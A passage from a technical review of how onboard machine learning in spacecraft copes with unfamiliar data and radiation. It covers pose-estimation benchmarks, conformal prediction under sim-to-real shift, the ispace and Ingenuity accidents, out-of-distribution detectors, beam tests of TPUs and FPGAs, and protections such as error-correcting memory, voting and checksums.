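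The network reached 86.9 percent accuracy, but the test pictures, like the training pictures, came from Sentinel-2. The team's checklist therefore includes a trial on a small set of pictures from another satellite with the same type of camera. This is a sensible test, and probably the closest to conditions in orbit that is available before launch.

The team also tried to simulate the seasons. It divided the pictures into four seasonal blocks, trained the model on one block, tested it on the next, and then added that block to the training data before the next round. Accuracy on the new block fell in the second round and rose in the third. Bonham-Carter and colleagues think it rose because the model had by then trained on three quarters of the data. They also say that the blocks were not a true sequence in time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a model's accuracy would change over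 time in orbit.

A change of camera can greatly affect a model's performance. Du and colleagues, whose compressed foundation model ran on the Space Station, measured this effect with pictures from the Kanyini satellite. The model had learned to outline clouds in Sentinel-2 pictures, in which a pixel covers 10 to 20 metres of ground. A Kanyini pixel covers 75 metres, so it blends details that the model had learned to use. The two cameras also record different values for the same material.

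The test score is the area that both the model and the correct label assign to a class, divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over cloud and clear ground. It fell from 84 percent on Sentinel-2 pictures to 37 percent on Kanyini pictures. Tossing a coin for each pixel of a half-cloudy picture would score about 33 percent. The false positive rate, the share of clear ground marked as cloud, rose to 43 percent, so a satellite that used this model to decide which pictures to discard would have lost many good ones. After the team retrained the last part of the model on labelled Kanyini pictures, the score rose to 90 percent, so the pictures were not too hard to classify.

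The same model mapped floods slightly better on Kanyini pictures than on the familiar ones, scoring 82 percent instead of 79. Du and colleagues suggest that, for this task, the new camera's pictures may happen to be closer to the model's original training data, but nobody could have predicted one result from the other.

The run on the Space Station could not reveal a gap of this kind, because the team had sent the test scenes up from Earth. The scores matched those from the laboratory exactly. However, running the model heated the computer almost to its temperature limit, and it shut down automatically, which had never happened on the ground. The team solved this by using fewer processor cores.

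A satellite may also have to judge places and events that were not in its training data. *Embedding-Only Uplink for Onboard Retrieval Under Shift in Remote Sensing* (Sim, 2026) tested a method for this on the ground, using public satellite pictures. Operators send up short numerical summaries of labelled pictures, called embeddings, and the satellite labels each new picture using the stored summaries most similar to it. Across 15 sites, the method told cloudy pictures from clear ones with 92 percent accuracy. It named the right type of disaster 91 percent of the time, but the test pictures were other corners of the same scenes as the labelled pictures, which made the task much easier than recognising a new disaster.

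The method did worse on other tasks. It correctly identified whether a picture came from before or after a disaster 48 percent of the time. Comparing the picture with the average summary of each group raised this to 85 percent. Sim also tested the method in new places by having it look for buildings in one city using stored examples only from other cities. It scored 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gave 0.42. Comparing with averages scored 0.70, but with only five cities the difference could be due to chance. Sim did not test new cameras or new seasons, so the results cover only part of what a satellite would face.

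### Synthetic images of spacecraft

A spacecraft that approaches another to repair it or remove it from orbit needs to know the target's *pose*, meaning its position and orientation relative to the camera. Close-up pictures of the target usually do not exist before the rendezvous, so developers train the network that estimates pose on computer-generated ones. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy on real pictures the simulation-to-reality gap.

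*Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Park and D'Amico, 2022) describes SPEED+, the main public test of this gap, which is a set of pictures of a small satellite called Tango. Networks train on about 60,000 synthetic pictures and are then tested on photographs of a half-scale model in a laboratory at Stanford. In 6,740 of these photographs, called *lightbox*, soft light imitates the glow of the Earth, and in the other 2,791, called *sunlamp*, a harsh lamp imitates direct sunlight. There are also 25 pictures of the real Tango in orbit.

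This table gives the average error in orientation, in degrees. Random guessing would be off by about 126 degrees.

| Network | Synthetic | Lightbox | Sunlamp | Flight pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early baseline | not reported | 44.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| Same baseline, trained on laboratory pictures | not reported | 6.2 | 5.3 | not reported |
| SPNv2 (2022) | 1.0 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| SPNv3 (2024) | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
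| PAID-ViT (2026) | not reported | 12.3 | 11.8 | not reported |

In the early baseline, the large errors on the laboratory pictures came from training on a different kind of picture. When the same network trained on some of the laboratory pictures, it was off by only 5 or 6 degrees on the rest, which shows that these pictures are not much harder in themselves.

Researchers have since narrowed the gap a lot without using any laboratory pictures in training. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (Park and D'Amico, 2024) presents SPNv3, a network built for small onboard computers and trained on synthetic pictures with randomly altered textures, colours and noise. Park and D'Amico call it ready for flight, but its error under the harsh lamp is almost ten times its error on synthetic pictures. Newer networks are not always better. *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled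 Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAID-ViT, which computes the pose directly, without the geometric solver that many of the most accurate methods use. Xie and colleagues say it still needs testing on real pictures from orbit.

The most worrying result in the 2024 paper comes from comparing two versions of a network, one trained with *style augmentation*, which repaints each training picture in random textures, and one trained without it. They did almost equally well on synthetic pictures, with errors of 0.69 degrees with augmentation and 0.64 without, and on lightbox pictures, with errors of 6.2 and 6.5 degrees. On the 25 flight pictures, the errors were 2.4 degrees with augmentation and 36 without. Among the ground tests, only the sunlamp test gave some warning of this gap, with errors of 9.8 and 13.2 degrees. Twenty-five pictures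 of one satellite are thin evidence, but a team that chose by the synthetic score would have picked the version that did much worse in flight.

A 2019 competition on an earlier version of the dataset showed a similar drop in performance. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) compares the top ten entries on synthetic and real pictures. All ten did worse on the real pictures, by factors from 2.7 to 40. The organisers ranked the entries by their synthetic scores, and the winner had the largest drop, doing 40 times worse on real pictures. The runner-up's error score on those pictures was less than a third of the winner's.

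Dolgov traces the gap in SPEED+ to the rendering program, which draws sunlit foil and metal with a quick formula that misses the glints, hard shadows and overexposed patches of a real photograph. Adding more synthetic pictures does not supply these missing effects. Dolgov gave a deliberately simple network seven times as many pictures, along with more detailed features. Its error fell from 95 to 59 degrees on synthetic pictures, but only from 117 to 114 on pictures taken under the harsh lamp. Letting the last stage of the network adapt to spacecraft pictures helped more, reducing the errors to 18 and 88 degrees. These results are poor by current standards, but they show that an improvement on synthetic pictures may or may not carry over to real ones, depending on how the team achieved it.

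The laboratory is also only a substitute for space. Park and D'Amico note that the model satellite is made of cheaper materials with different surfaces, and that it is hard to predict how the camera and the target will age in orbit. Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications*, add that lens flare, faulty pixels and unfamiliar backgrounds can also change the images during a mission. A camera's images may therefore match the training data well at launch but less well five years later.

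### Wrong answers with high confidence

Large errors would matter less if the model's uncertainty estimate grew with them. *Conformal prediction* attaches a guaranteed margin of error to any trained model's predictions. Developers take, say, 999 labelled pictures not used in training, measure the model's error on each, and sort the errors by size. For a 90 percent guarantee, they use the 900th smallest error as the margin. If a new picture comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it will be within the margin at least 90 percent of the time.

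The guarantee holds for good and bad models alike, but only if new data come from the same source as the data used to set the margins. Dolgov set 90 percent margins on synthetic pictures, then tested them on real ones. The margins contained the true orientation for 21 to 38 percent of the lightbox pictures and 9 to 15 percent of the sunlamp pictures. The model's stated confidence stayed the same even though its estimates were badly wrong.

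Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) found the same problem using a more elaborate method in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*. Their network finds eleven known points on the satellite and draws a circle of uncertainty around each. The software then looks for all poses that fit the circles. If none fit, the operators at least know that something is wrong. In a silent failure, some poses fit but the true one is not among them. When the circles were sized using synthetic pictures, up to 43.5 percent of the real test pictures ended in silent failure.

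Chenni and colleagues reduced this to at most 3.3 percent without retraining the network. They used a second kind of network to repaint the labelled synthetic pictures in the style of the laboratory photographs, then used the repainted pictures to set the margins. Repainting changes the look of the satellite but not its pose, so the labels stay correct. The method restored the guaranteed coverage at levels of 90 percent or less, but not at higher levels.

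The repainting network did not need labels for the laboratory photographs, but it had to learn the style from them. This is a weakness because a real mission has no pictures of its target until the spacecraft approaches it. The team would have to rely on laboratory pictures or wait for the first ones from the approach, and the spacecraft may already need the margins by then.

### Two accidents in conventional software

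None of these tests put a spacecraft at risk. The closest evidence on actual losses comes from two accidents in which conventional software, rather than a learned model, met conditions its designers had not planned for.

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, the company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon. According to the analysis that ispace published a month later, the lander passed over the rim of a crater on its way to the landing site, and its measured altitude suddenly rose by about 3 kilometres. The reading was correct, but the software had a filter that rejected any reading too far from the lander's estimate, on the assumption that such a jump meant a broken sensor. From then on the lander used only the estimate. When the estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

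ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, the point at which a team normally settles the design. Engineers simulated the landing many times, but the simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The missing test was a simulated descent across that crater rim.

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity made its 72nd and last flight on 18 January 2024. It tracked its motion by following pebbles and other features in pictures from a downward-facing camera. Its designers had assumed flat ground with plenty of texture, which was reasonable for the five test flights they had planned. The last flight took place over steep, almost featureless ripples of sand.

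JPL investigated the accident with the company AeroVironment and published its findings in December 2024. About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to follow. The investigators think the helicopter most likely came down with too much sideways speed, hit the slope of a ripple, and tilted so fast that its rotor blades snapped. They cannot be certain because they had only limited data and a few pictures.

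The team had not tested Ingenuity's navigation system over smooth, sloping sand, and had little reason to when it was preparing for five flights over pebbles. The 71 earlier flights did not make up for this, because they were evidence only about the kinds of ground Ingenuity had already crossed.

### How a detector recognises unfamiliar data

ispace's filter was a simple detector of unusual data, and it raised a false alarm. An *out-of-distribution detector* does a similar job for a learned model. It gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

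A density detector estimates $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, how common inputs like $x$ were in training, and flags inputs for which this estimate is low. This works well for a few sensor readings but can fail badly for pictures, which have thousands of values. For example, if an input has 1,000 independent values, each normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, the input with the highest density is all zeros. But the squares of the values in a typical input add up to about 1,000, so an input of all zeros would be extremely unusual. Similarly, a density detector may give a nearly blank picture a high score and fail to flag it.

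Other detectors measure distance in feature space. They take the list of features $f(x)$ that the network computes inside itself and compare it with the features of the training pictures. A simple version is

$$d^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{f_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is the training average of feature $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is its usual spread. Suppose that one feature averages 10 with a spread of 1, and another averages 50 with a spread of 10. A new picture with values of 13 and 60 gives $d^2 = 3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. The first feature contributes most, although it moved less, because it hardly ever moves that far. Fuller versions also allow for features that rise and fall together. This method misses anything the network never learned to represent. If a cloud detector's features respond only to brightness and smoothness, a smoke plume with the brightness and smoothness of a cloud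 will look perfectly familiar.

Developers can also train several networks from different random starting weights and see whether they agree. Training makes their answers similar on familiar pictures, but they may differ on unfamiliar ones. If three networks put the chance of cloud at 0.95, 0.50 and 0.10, the picture is probably unlike those they were trained on. Agreement is weaker evidence that a picture is familiar, because networks trained on the same pictures are prone to common-cause failure.

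Running several networks also takes several times as much computing as running one. SPNv3 needs only about 34 milliseconds per picture on a small graphics processor, and Park and D'Amico think a spacecraft might run a few copies in real time, but many onboard computers could not. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that limited computing power restricts the monitoring as well as the model.

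Banerjee and colleagues use a method that gets a similar signal from one network. It asks how much the answer would change if the weights moved in ways that the training data would have allowed:

$$\text{uncertainty}(x) \approx \mathrm{Tr}(F_x \Sigma)$$

$\Sigma$ describes how loosely the training data constrain each weight, and $F_x$ describes how strongly the answer for this picture depends on each weight. In the simplest case, the formula multiplies these two numbers for each weight and adds up the results. For example, suppose the answer depends on two weights, with a sensitivity of 4 to each. If the training data constrain the first tightly, with a variance of 0.01, and barely constrain the second, with a variance of 1, the first adds 0.04 to the uncertainty and the second adds 4. A picture that relies on the second weight gets a high score because the training data do little to determine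 its answer.

All of these detectors examine one input at a time, so they would all miss the extra ice in the earlier example, because each ice picture resembles ice pictures from training. To catch the change, operators have to track how often ice appears. In 100 pictures they would expect about 5 with ice, give or take 2, so 30 would be unmistakable. Concept shift is even harder to catch because the right answers can change while the inputs look the same. In that case, no detector that examines inputs alone can find the change, and somebody has to check the model's answers against the truth.

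### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if real anomalies are rare. Suppose that one picture in 1,000 is truly anomalous, and that the detector catches 95 percent of these but also flags 2 percent of normal pictures. Out of 100,000 pictures:

- 100 are anomalous, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are normal, and the detector flags 1,998 of them.

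Of the 2,093 alarms, fewer than one in twenty is real. For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that still caught 95 percent of the anomalies could flag only about one normal picture in 1,000. At one picture per second, it would still raise a false alarm roughly every 17 minutes.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then the detector misses more real anomalies. They can also wait for three alarms in a row, which would cut a false alarm rate of 2 percent to eight in a million if false alarms were independent. But pictures taken a second apart are nearly the same, so a harmless reflection that sets off the detector once will probably set it off again.

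The 2 percent false alarm rate is also only an estimate. Engineers normally set the threshold with pictures from before launch, so the rate can change with the camera, just as the model's accuracy can. A detector trained on Sentinel-2 pictures might have flagged almost everything from Kanyini. The operators could not have told from the alarms alone that the flood maps were reliable and the cloud maps were not.

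## What does radiation do to a neural network, and what protects it?

A model can also fail on an image similar to its training data if radiation corrupts the computation. Spacecraft are exposed to protons in the Earth's radiation belts, particles from the Sun and cosmic rays from beyond the solar system. A particle that passes through a chip knocks electrons loose, and the stray charge can flip a stored bit, cause a calculation error or damage the chip.

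### What particles do to chips

*Total dose* damage accumulates as charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers, until the transistors leak current or stop switching properly. Engineers measure the dose in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, estimate that a well-shielded chip in the low orbit Google is considering for data centres would absorb about 150 rads a year.

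A single particle can also do immediate harm. In a *latch-up*, it opens an unintended path between the chip's power supply and ground, and the surge of current may burn the chip unless something cuts the power. A *functional interrupt* leaves the control logic stuck, so the chip hangs until someone restarts it. A *single-event upset* changes stored or processed bits but leaves the hardware intact. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, consider upsets the harder problem, because a satellite can detect permanent damage fairly easily, while an upset can go unnoticed until a program gives a wrong result.

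Upset rates depend heavily on the memory chip and the orbit. Wang and colleagues cite a rate of about 4.8 bit flips per ten million bits per day, based on three years of records from the satellite JASON-2, which flew at 1,336 kilometres. At that rate, a 40-megabyte program would get more than 150 flips a day. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites a typical low-orbit rate about a thousand times lower, which would mean one flip every six days in the same program. It also cites a rate of one flip per hundred bits per day for extreme solar storms in geostationary orbit, which would mean about three million flips a day in that program.

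### Why the position of the bit matters

Developers usually train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number has a sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number $e$, and 23 fraction bits that encode a whole number $m$. For ordinary numbers, the value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{23}}\right)$$

A weight of 0.5 has $s=0$, $e=126$ and $m=0$. In binary, 126 is 01111110. The effect of one flip depends on where it lands:

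- The lowest fraction bit changes the weight to 0.50000006.
- The sign bit changes it to −0.5.
- The lowest exponent bit makes $e=127$ and the weight 1.
- The top exponent bit makes $e=254$ and the weight $2^{127}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

Most trained weights have a magnitude below 2, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit always makes the number enormous or invalid. Only one bit in 32 is this dangerous, but at the JASON-2 rate, a 40-megabyte network in unprotected memory would still have about five such flips a day.

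Many onboard models store their weights as 8-bit integers instead, which saves memory and power. Each integer counts steps of a fixed size, so with steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 50. Flipping the top bit changes the integer by 128 steps, to −78, and the weight becomes −0.78. This is a serious error, but no single flip can change the weight by more.

### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

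Suppose this weight multiplies one feature in the last layer of a cloud detector like SpIRIT's. For a picture in which that feature equals 1, the weight should add 0.5 to the sum that sets the probability of cloud. With the floating-point error it adds $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, and the detector reports a cloud probability of 1, whatever the other features are.

Whether a given bit flip causes a wrong answer depends on the picture. The 8-bit error lowers the sum by 1.28. If the sum was 1 before the error, the probability of cloud drops from 0.73 to 0.43, and the detector wrongly calls the picture clear. If the sum was 4, the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.94, and the answer stays the same. If the feature is 0, the faulty weight has no effect.

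A bit flip in a stored weight affects every picture until something rewrites the weight. A brief fault in a multiplier affects only the calculation under way, but later layers use the result, so the error can spread through the rest of the network.

Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, distinguish three outcomes of a fault. The program may crash or hang, finish with the correct output, or finish with a wrong output that no error check reports, which is *silent data corruption*. They call silent corruption tolerable if the network's probabilities change but its chosen class does not, and critical if the class changes.

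Crashes are the easiest of these to handle, because a timer called a *watchdog* can restart a program that stops responding. But neural networks tend not to crash. Wang and colleagues explain that an ordinary program has many points where stored values determine what runs next, so a flipped bit can send it to the wrong instructions. A network mostly runs the same multiplications in the same order, so a flipped bit produces wrong numbers but the program still finishes on time.

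### Testing chips in particle beams

Researchers study these faults by putting a working chip in a particle beam, which delivers years of exposure in minutes, or by deliberately changing bits in a program or simulated chip, which is called *fault injection*. A beam produces real faults but does not reveal where each one started. With fault injection, which is much cheaper, researchers know where each fault started, but the results are accurate only if the injected faults are the kinds that radiation causes.

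Early beam results were fairly reassuring. In *Reliability of Google's Tensor Processing Units for Embedded Applications*, Rech and Rech (2022) tested small tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips built for the multiplications in neural networks. They exposed the chips to as many neutrons as they would naturally receive in more than 30 million years. The error rate was high, but most errors changed the numbers slightly without changing the classification.

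In their 2025 test, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues used the same type of chip to run vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and work out how the patches relate. The test included more than 266 hours of neutron exposure, each minute of which equalled 1,844 years of natural exposure. One model with twice as many attention heads, the units that compare patches, was more accurate than a smaller one but had 5.3 times its rate of silent corruption.

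The team also collected corrupted outputs from separate parts of the network and fed them into the full model. Faults were most frequent in the large inner layers but rarely changed the answer there. In the first step, which condenses each patch into a short list of numbers, 15 to 20 percent of the silent corruptions led to a wrong class. Developers could run this step twice with very little added computation.

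### Errors in rectangles

Fault-injection studies have usually flipped one bit at a time. Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, checked this practice against the largest set of beam tests described here. They exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions, in amounts equivalent to 104 million years on the ground and more than 1,000 years of a space mission. The faults corrupted rectangular regions of a layer's output, rather than the single number expected under the single-bit model.

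This is plausible because the multipliers in a TPU form a grid, called a *systolic array*, in which each unit passes numbers to its neighbours. One bad number or control signal can therefore affect a whole group of results.

The shape of the error matters because networks often average over many values. If a layer outputs a 64-by-64 grid and the next step averages all 4,096 values, one value that is too high by 10 raises the average by about 0.002, which would rarely change a classifier's answer. If an 8-by-16 block of values is too high by 10, the average rises by about 0.31, which could easily change the answer.

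Single-bit studies are still useful for faults in stored weights, where a particle flips one bit or a few neighbouring ones. For faults in the computing logic, they inject the wrong kind of error, so their failure rates are not reliable evidence for a flight decision unless someone has compared them with a beam test. The beam results do not prove that every earlier study was too optimistic, because an injected flip in a top exponent bit can be worse than a block of small errors.

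The 2026 team built an injector, TPU-FI, that reproduces the errors seen in the beams. Its predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the measured ones on average. In six million injections, the most vulnerable layers were convolutional layers, which slide small filters over a picture, and fully connected layers, which connect every input to every output. The same kind of fault also spread along different paths depending on the picture, especially in networks with attention, so a test with only a handful of pictures can mislead. Sadati Seyedmahaleh (2025), in *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection*, describes the approach behind the tool, in which a small number of hardware experiments supplies realistic faults and cheap software repeats them on a large scale.

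A follow-up paper, *The Anatomy of a Misprediction* (Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026), traces faults in systolic arrays from the silicon to the wrong answer. It combines neutron and proton beam tests with hardware simulation and software fault injection, and identifies the error patterns that end in a wrong prediction. Designers need this information to decide which circuits to protect, because a circuit can fail often without affecting any answers.

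The same problem affects *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), chips whose circuits depend on a configuration file held in memory. A flipped bit in that file changes the circuit itself until the file is reloaded. In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) ran fourteen networks on such a chip and flipped bits in its configuration. They found critical weaknesses that flipping bits in the networks alone had not revealed.

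### Thirty-nine birds in a row

A proton-beam test in Poland shows how little ordinary monitoring can reveal. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial board with no special protection, on which an FPGA ran a small image classifier under Linux. The board repeatedly classified ten pictures, in blocks of 100 answers, while protons of 20 to 58 million electronvolts struck it. During the monitored periods, about 43 billion protons hit each square centimetre.

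The work stopped seven times. Two of these stops needed only a restart of the program, four needed a reboot or reset of the board, and for one the team stopped the beam and cycled the power. Two other blocks finished on time but with wrong answers. In the worse one, the first 61 answers were correct and the other 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird.

Throughout those 39 answers, the program kept running and produced an answer every 23 or 24 milliseconds, as usual. The system log contained no related error, and the power readings were normal. A memory test had passed just before the block, but it covered only 0.5 percent of the memory. The team knew about the fault only because it could compare the answers with the correct ones, which a satellite photographing new ground would not have. The fault might have lasted much longer if the test had not reloaded the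 accelerator after every 100 answers.

The experiment cannot give a precise error rate. Records of the answers survived for only 62 of the 92 blocks, and they were sparsest at the energies where the wrong answers occurred. All nine events occurred while a wide beam covered the surrounding memory and circuitry as well as the main chip. The memory may have been the cause, but the wide-beam runs also came later, when the board had already taken more radiation.

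### Commercial chips for orbital data centres

Companies now want to put much larger chips into orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Google's Trillium, a data-centre TPU, along with its host computer, in a 67-million-electronvolt proton beam. They measured the average dose between events, and dividing it by 150 rad a year gives the expected time between events in orbit:

| Event | Average dose per event | Expected interval in orbit |
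|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption in one TPU | 14 to 20 rad | 5 to 7 weeks |
| Memory error that the TPU detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 3.5 months |
| Crash traced to the host's main memory | 400 rad | 2.7 years |
| Crash traced to the host's processor | 450 rad | 3 years |
| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rad | 33 years |

Silent corruption is by far the most frequent event. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that it affects about one in three million answers if the chip gives one answer a second, and they think this rate is probably acceptable for inference. That seems right for most single chatbot answers. Training is more worrying because thousands of chips work on the same weights for weeks. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would have about ten silent corruptions an hour. The team says the effect on training needs further study.

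Total dose looks like a smaller obstacle. A five-year mission would expose the chip to about 750 rad. The TPU's high-speed memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, and the rest of one chip still worked at 15,000 rad. But the test beam contained only protons, and cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei, which deposit more charge along their path and are more likely to cause latch-up.

Flight tests should help. Google's first test satellite will carry four TPUs and is meant to handle tasks for a year, but overheating limits each run to 15 minutes, according to Haslam (2026), in *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*. Four chips running continuously would have about 35 silent corruptions in a year, so the team can expect only a few from such short runs. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*, reports plans to launch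 a system with 72 Nvidia graphics processors in 2027. The TPU figures cannot replace a test of those processors, because sensitivity to radiation depends on the manufacturing process and the circuit design.

### Error-correcting memory and scrubbing

The oldest protection is to buy chips designed to withstand radiation, but these are slow and expensive. Most low-cost satellites use ordinary chips and add protection around them.

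*Error-correcting memory* stores extra check bits with the data. Each check bit records whether a certain group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap, so when one bit flips, the combination of check bits that no longer match identifies it. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, corrects any single flip and detects any two. Protecting data in smaller pieces takes proportionally more memory. Wang and colleagues put the overhead of correcting one flip in every 8-bit byte at 5 extra bits, or 62.5 percent more memory.

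Correction fails if a second flip hits the same group before anything repairs the first. *Scrubbing* means reading through the memory regularly and writing back the corrected data. At the JASON-2 rate, a 72-bit group gets about 0.000034 flips a day, and the chance of two in one day is roughly half the square of that:

$$\frac{(3.4 \times 10^{-5})^2}{2} \approx 6 \times 10^{-10}$$

Forty megabytes contain five million such groups, so daily scrubbing would leave about one uncorrectable error a year, and hourly scrubbing about one in 22 years. Scrubbing has to write the corrected data back, which an ordinary read may not do. On the board that Memon and colleagues tested, the processor's internal memory corrected the copy it delivered but left the stored bit wrong, so error reports from one address recurred across nine blocks.

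The calculation assumes that flips are independent, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that more than 5 percent of radiation errors involve several neighbouring cells. Memory designers can reduce the harm by placing neighbouring cells in different groups.

Memory protection also does not correct faults that begin in the multipliers. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports neutron tests of graphics processors in which error correction cut the overall error rate about tenfold but did not reduce the critical errors or the multiple errors that came from unprotected units. A team that looked only at the overall rate would therefore overestimate the gain in safety.

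### Voting and its costs

*Triple redundancy* covers calculations as well as memory. Three copies do the same work and a voter takes the majority. If each copy is right with probability $R$ and the copies fail independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

For $R = 0.99$ this gives about 0.9997, so the chance of failure falls from 1 percent to 0.03 percent. Voting helps less when the copies are less reliable. $R = 0.9$ gives 0.972, and below 0.5 the majority vote is less reliable than a single copy. Three copies also need at least three times the chip area and more power.

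The formula leaves out everything the copies share. If a voter or power supply fails with a probability of 0.1 percent, the total chance of failure rises from 0.03 to 0.13 percent, and most of it now comes from the shared part. This is *common-cause failure* again, and *Single-event upset simulation and detection in configuration memory*, by Austin, Major and colleagues, describes an example from orbit. Two FPGA computers spent 5 and 13 months on the International Space Station. Each had four identical processor cores that stopped at checkpoints so that a voter could compare their outputs. If one core's output differed, the computer rebuilt that core from a stored file and copied good data into its memory.

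The team had estimated that three or four cores would fail per computer per day, which makes voting and repair essential. But one computer had a fault in several cores at once, which the voting scheme was supposed to make extremely unlikely. Austin and colleagues think a particle hit the voter or the configuration memory, which all four cores depend on. When they flipped configuration bits one by one on an identical computer on the ground, some flips produced a similar failure, which supports their explanation but does not prove it.

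Designers can save power by using redundancy only when it matters. Tedeschi and colleagues designed Safe-NEureka, an accelerator whose array of computing units splits into two halves. In redundant mode, both halves do the same calculation at slightly different times, so one disturbance is less likely to corrupt both in the same way. If the results differ, the hardware repeats the step. In fault-injection simulations, this mode reduced faulty runs by 96 percent, but it lowered throughput by 48 percent and energy efficiency by 53 percent. In fast mode, the halves work on different data, and throughput falls by 5 percent and energy efficiency by 11 percent. The added hardware increases chip area by 15 percent.

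A satellite could use the fast mode to screen pictures for clouds and the redundant mode to avoid a collision. It is sensible to use redundancy where an error would do more harm, although roughly one in 25 of the original faulty runs would remain.

Designers can also duplicate only the most sensitive circuits. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) reports that copying a small fraction of one commercial accelerator's blocks and strengthening storage cells in others was enough to meet the strictest safety level for cars. These changes added 38 percent to the chip area, far less than a full second copy would.

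### Range limits and checksums

Range limits protect against huge numbers with less overhead. Developers record the range of values that each layer normally produces, and the software replaces anything outside it. If a layer's outputs never exceed 20 in testing, the software replaces $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ with 20 or 0. The answer may still be wrong, but the faulty number no longer outweighs everything else.

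Wang and colleagues combined range limits on outputs with a way for the network to answer early, before faults in later layers can affect the result. In tests with simulated radiation errors on a type of processor that has flown in orbit, this almost eliminated the errors' effect and made inference 8 to 33 percent faster. Range limits miss errors that leave a layer's output within its usual range, which could happen with the bit flip that changes an 8-bit value from 0.5 to −0.78.

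A *checksum* can find such errors, because it checks the arithmetic rather than the size of the result. Take a layer with two rows of weights, $(1,2)$ and $(3,4)$, and the input $(5,6)$. The outputs should be

$$1 \times 5 + 2 \times 6 = 17, \qquad 3 \times 5 + 4 \times 6 = 39$$

Before the flight, the developers add up the columns of weights to get a checksum row, $(1+3,\; 2+4) = (4,6)$. The chip multiplies this row by the same input:

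$$4 \times 5 + 6 \times 6 = 56$$

The two outputs must also sum to 56, and they do. If a particle flips one bit and turns 39 into 47, the outputs sum to 64. The software detects the mismatch and repeats the calculation.

A checksum misses some errors. If one bit flip turns 17 into 1 and another turns 39 into 55, the sum is still 56. A checksum also cannot detect a picture that was corrupt when it reached the layer, since both sides of the comparison use the same wrong input.

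In a large layer, one extra row adds very little arithmetic, but real chips work in small blocks, and each block needs its own check. *TR-ABFT*, by Hua, Bai and colleagues, presents a version for 8-bit chips on spacecraft that adds 6 to 25 percent to the computation, depending on the network. It runs on the existing multipliers and needs no new hardware. Its form of remainder arithmetic removes many of the cases in which two flips cancel out. Detecting wrong arithmetic this way takes much less computation than running the whole network twice.

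### A damaged processor on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover shows what software can do with a chip that radiation has probably already damaged. As the rover drives, its estimate of its position becomes less certain, and people on Earth normally correct it by comparing the rover's pictures with a map made from orbit. Its engineers wanted the rover to do this itself. Its main computers withstand radiation but run at only 133 megahertz. The rover also had a commercial phone processor, which it had used to communicate with the helicopter Ingenuity. NASA says the phone processor runs more than 100 times faster than the main computers.

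In JPL's account, *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that the phone processor has no error-correcting main memory. A simulation of harsh conditions in geostationary orbit predicted about 4,300 flipped bits a day in the processor. The engineers therefore planned to run each calculation twice and accept the position only if the results were identical. The program matches images by conventional methods, not with a trained network, but the same protection would work for a network.

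In a trial on 24 January 2025, the two results differed by one millimetre, so the rover rejected them. Further runs also gave slightly inconsistent data. The engineers suspected *weak bits*, memory cells that can no longer hold their charge for the 64 milliseconds that normally pass between refreshes. Years of radiation can cause weak bits.

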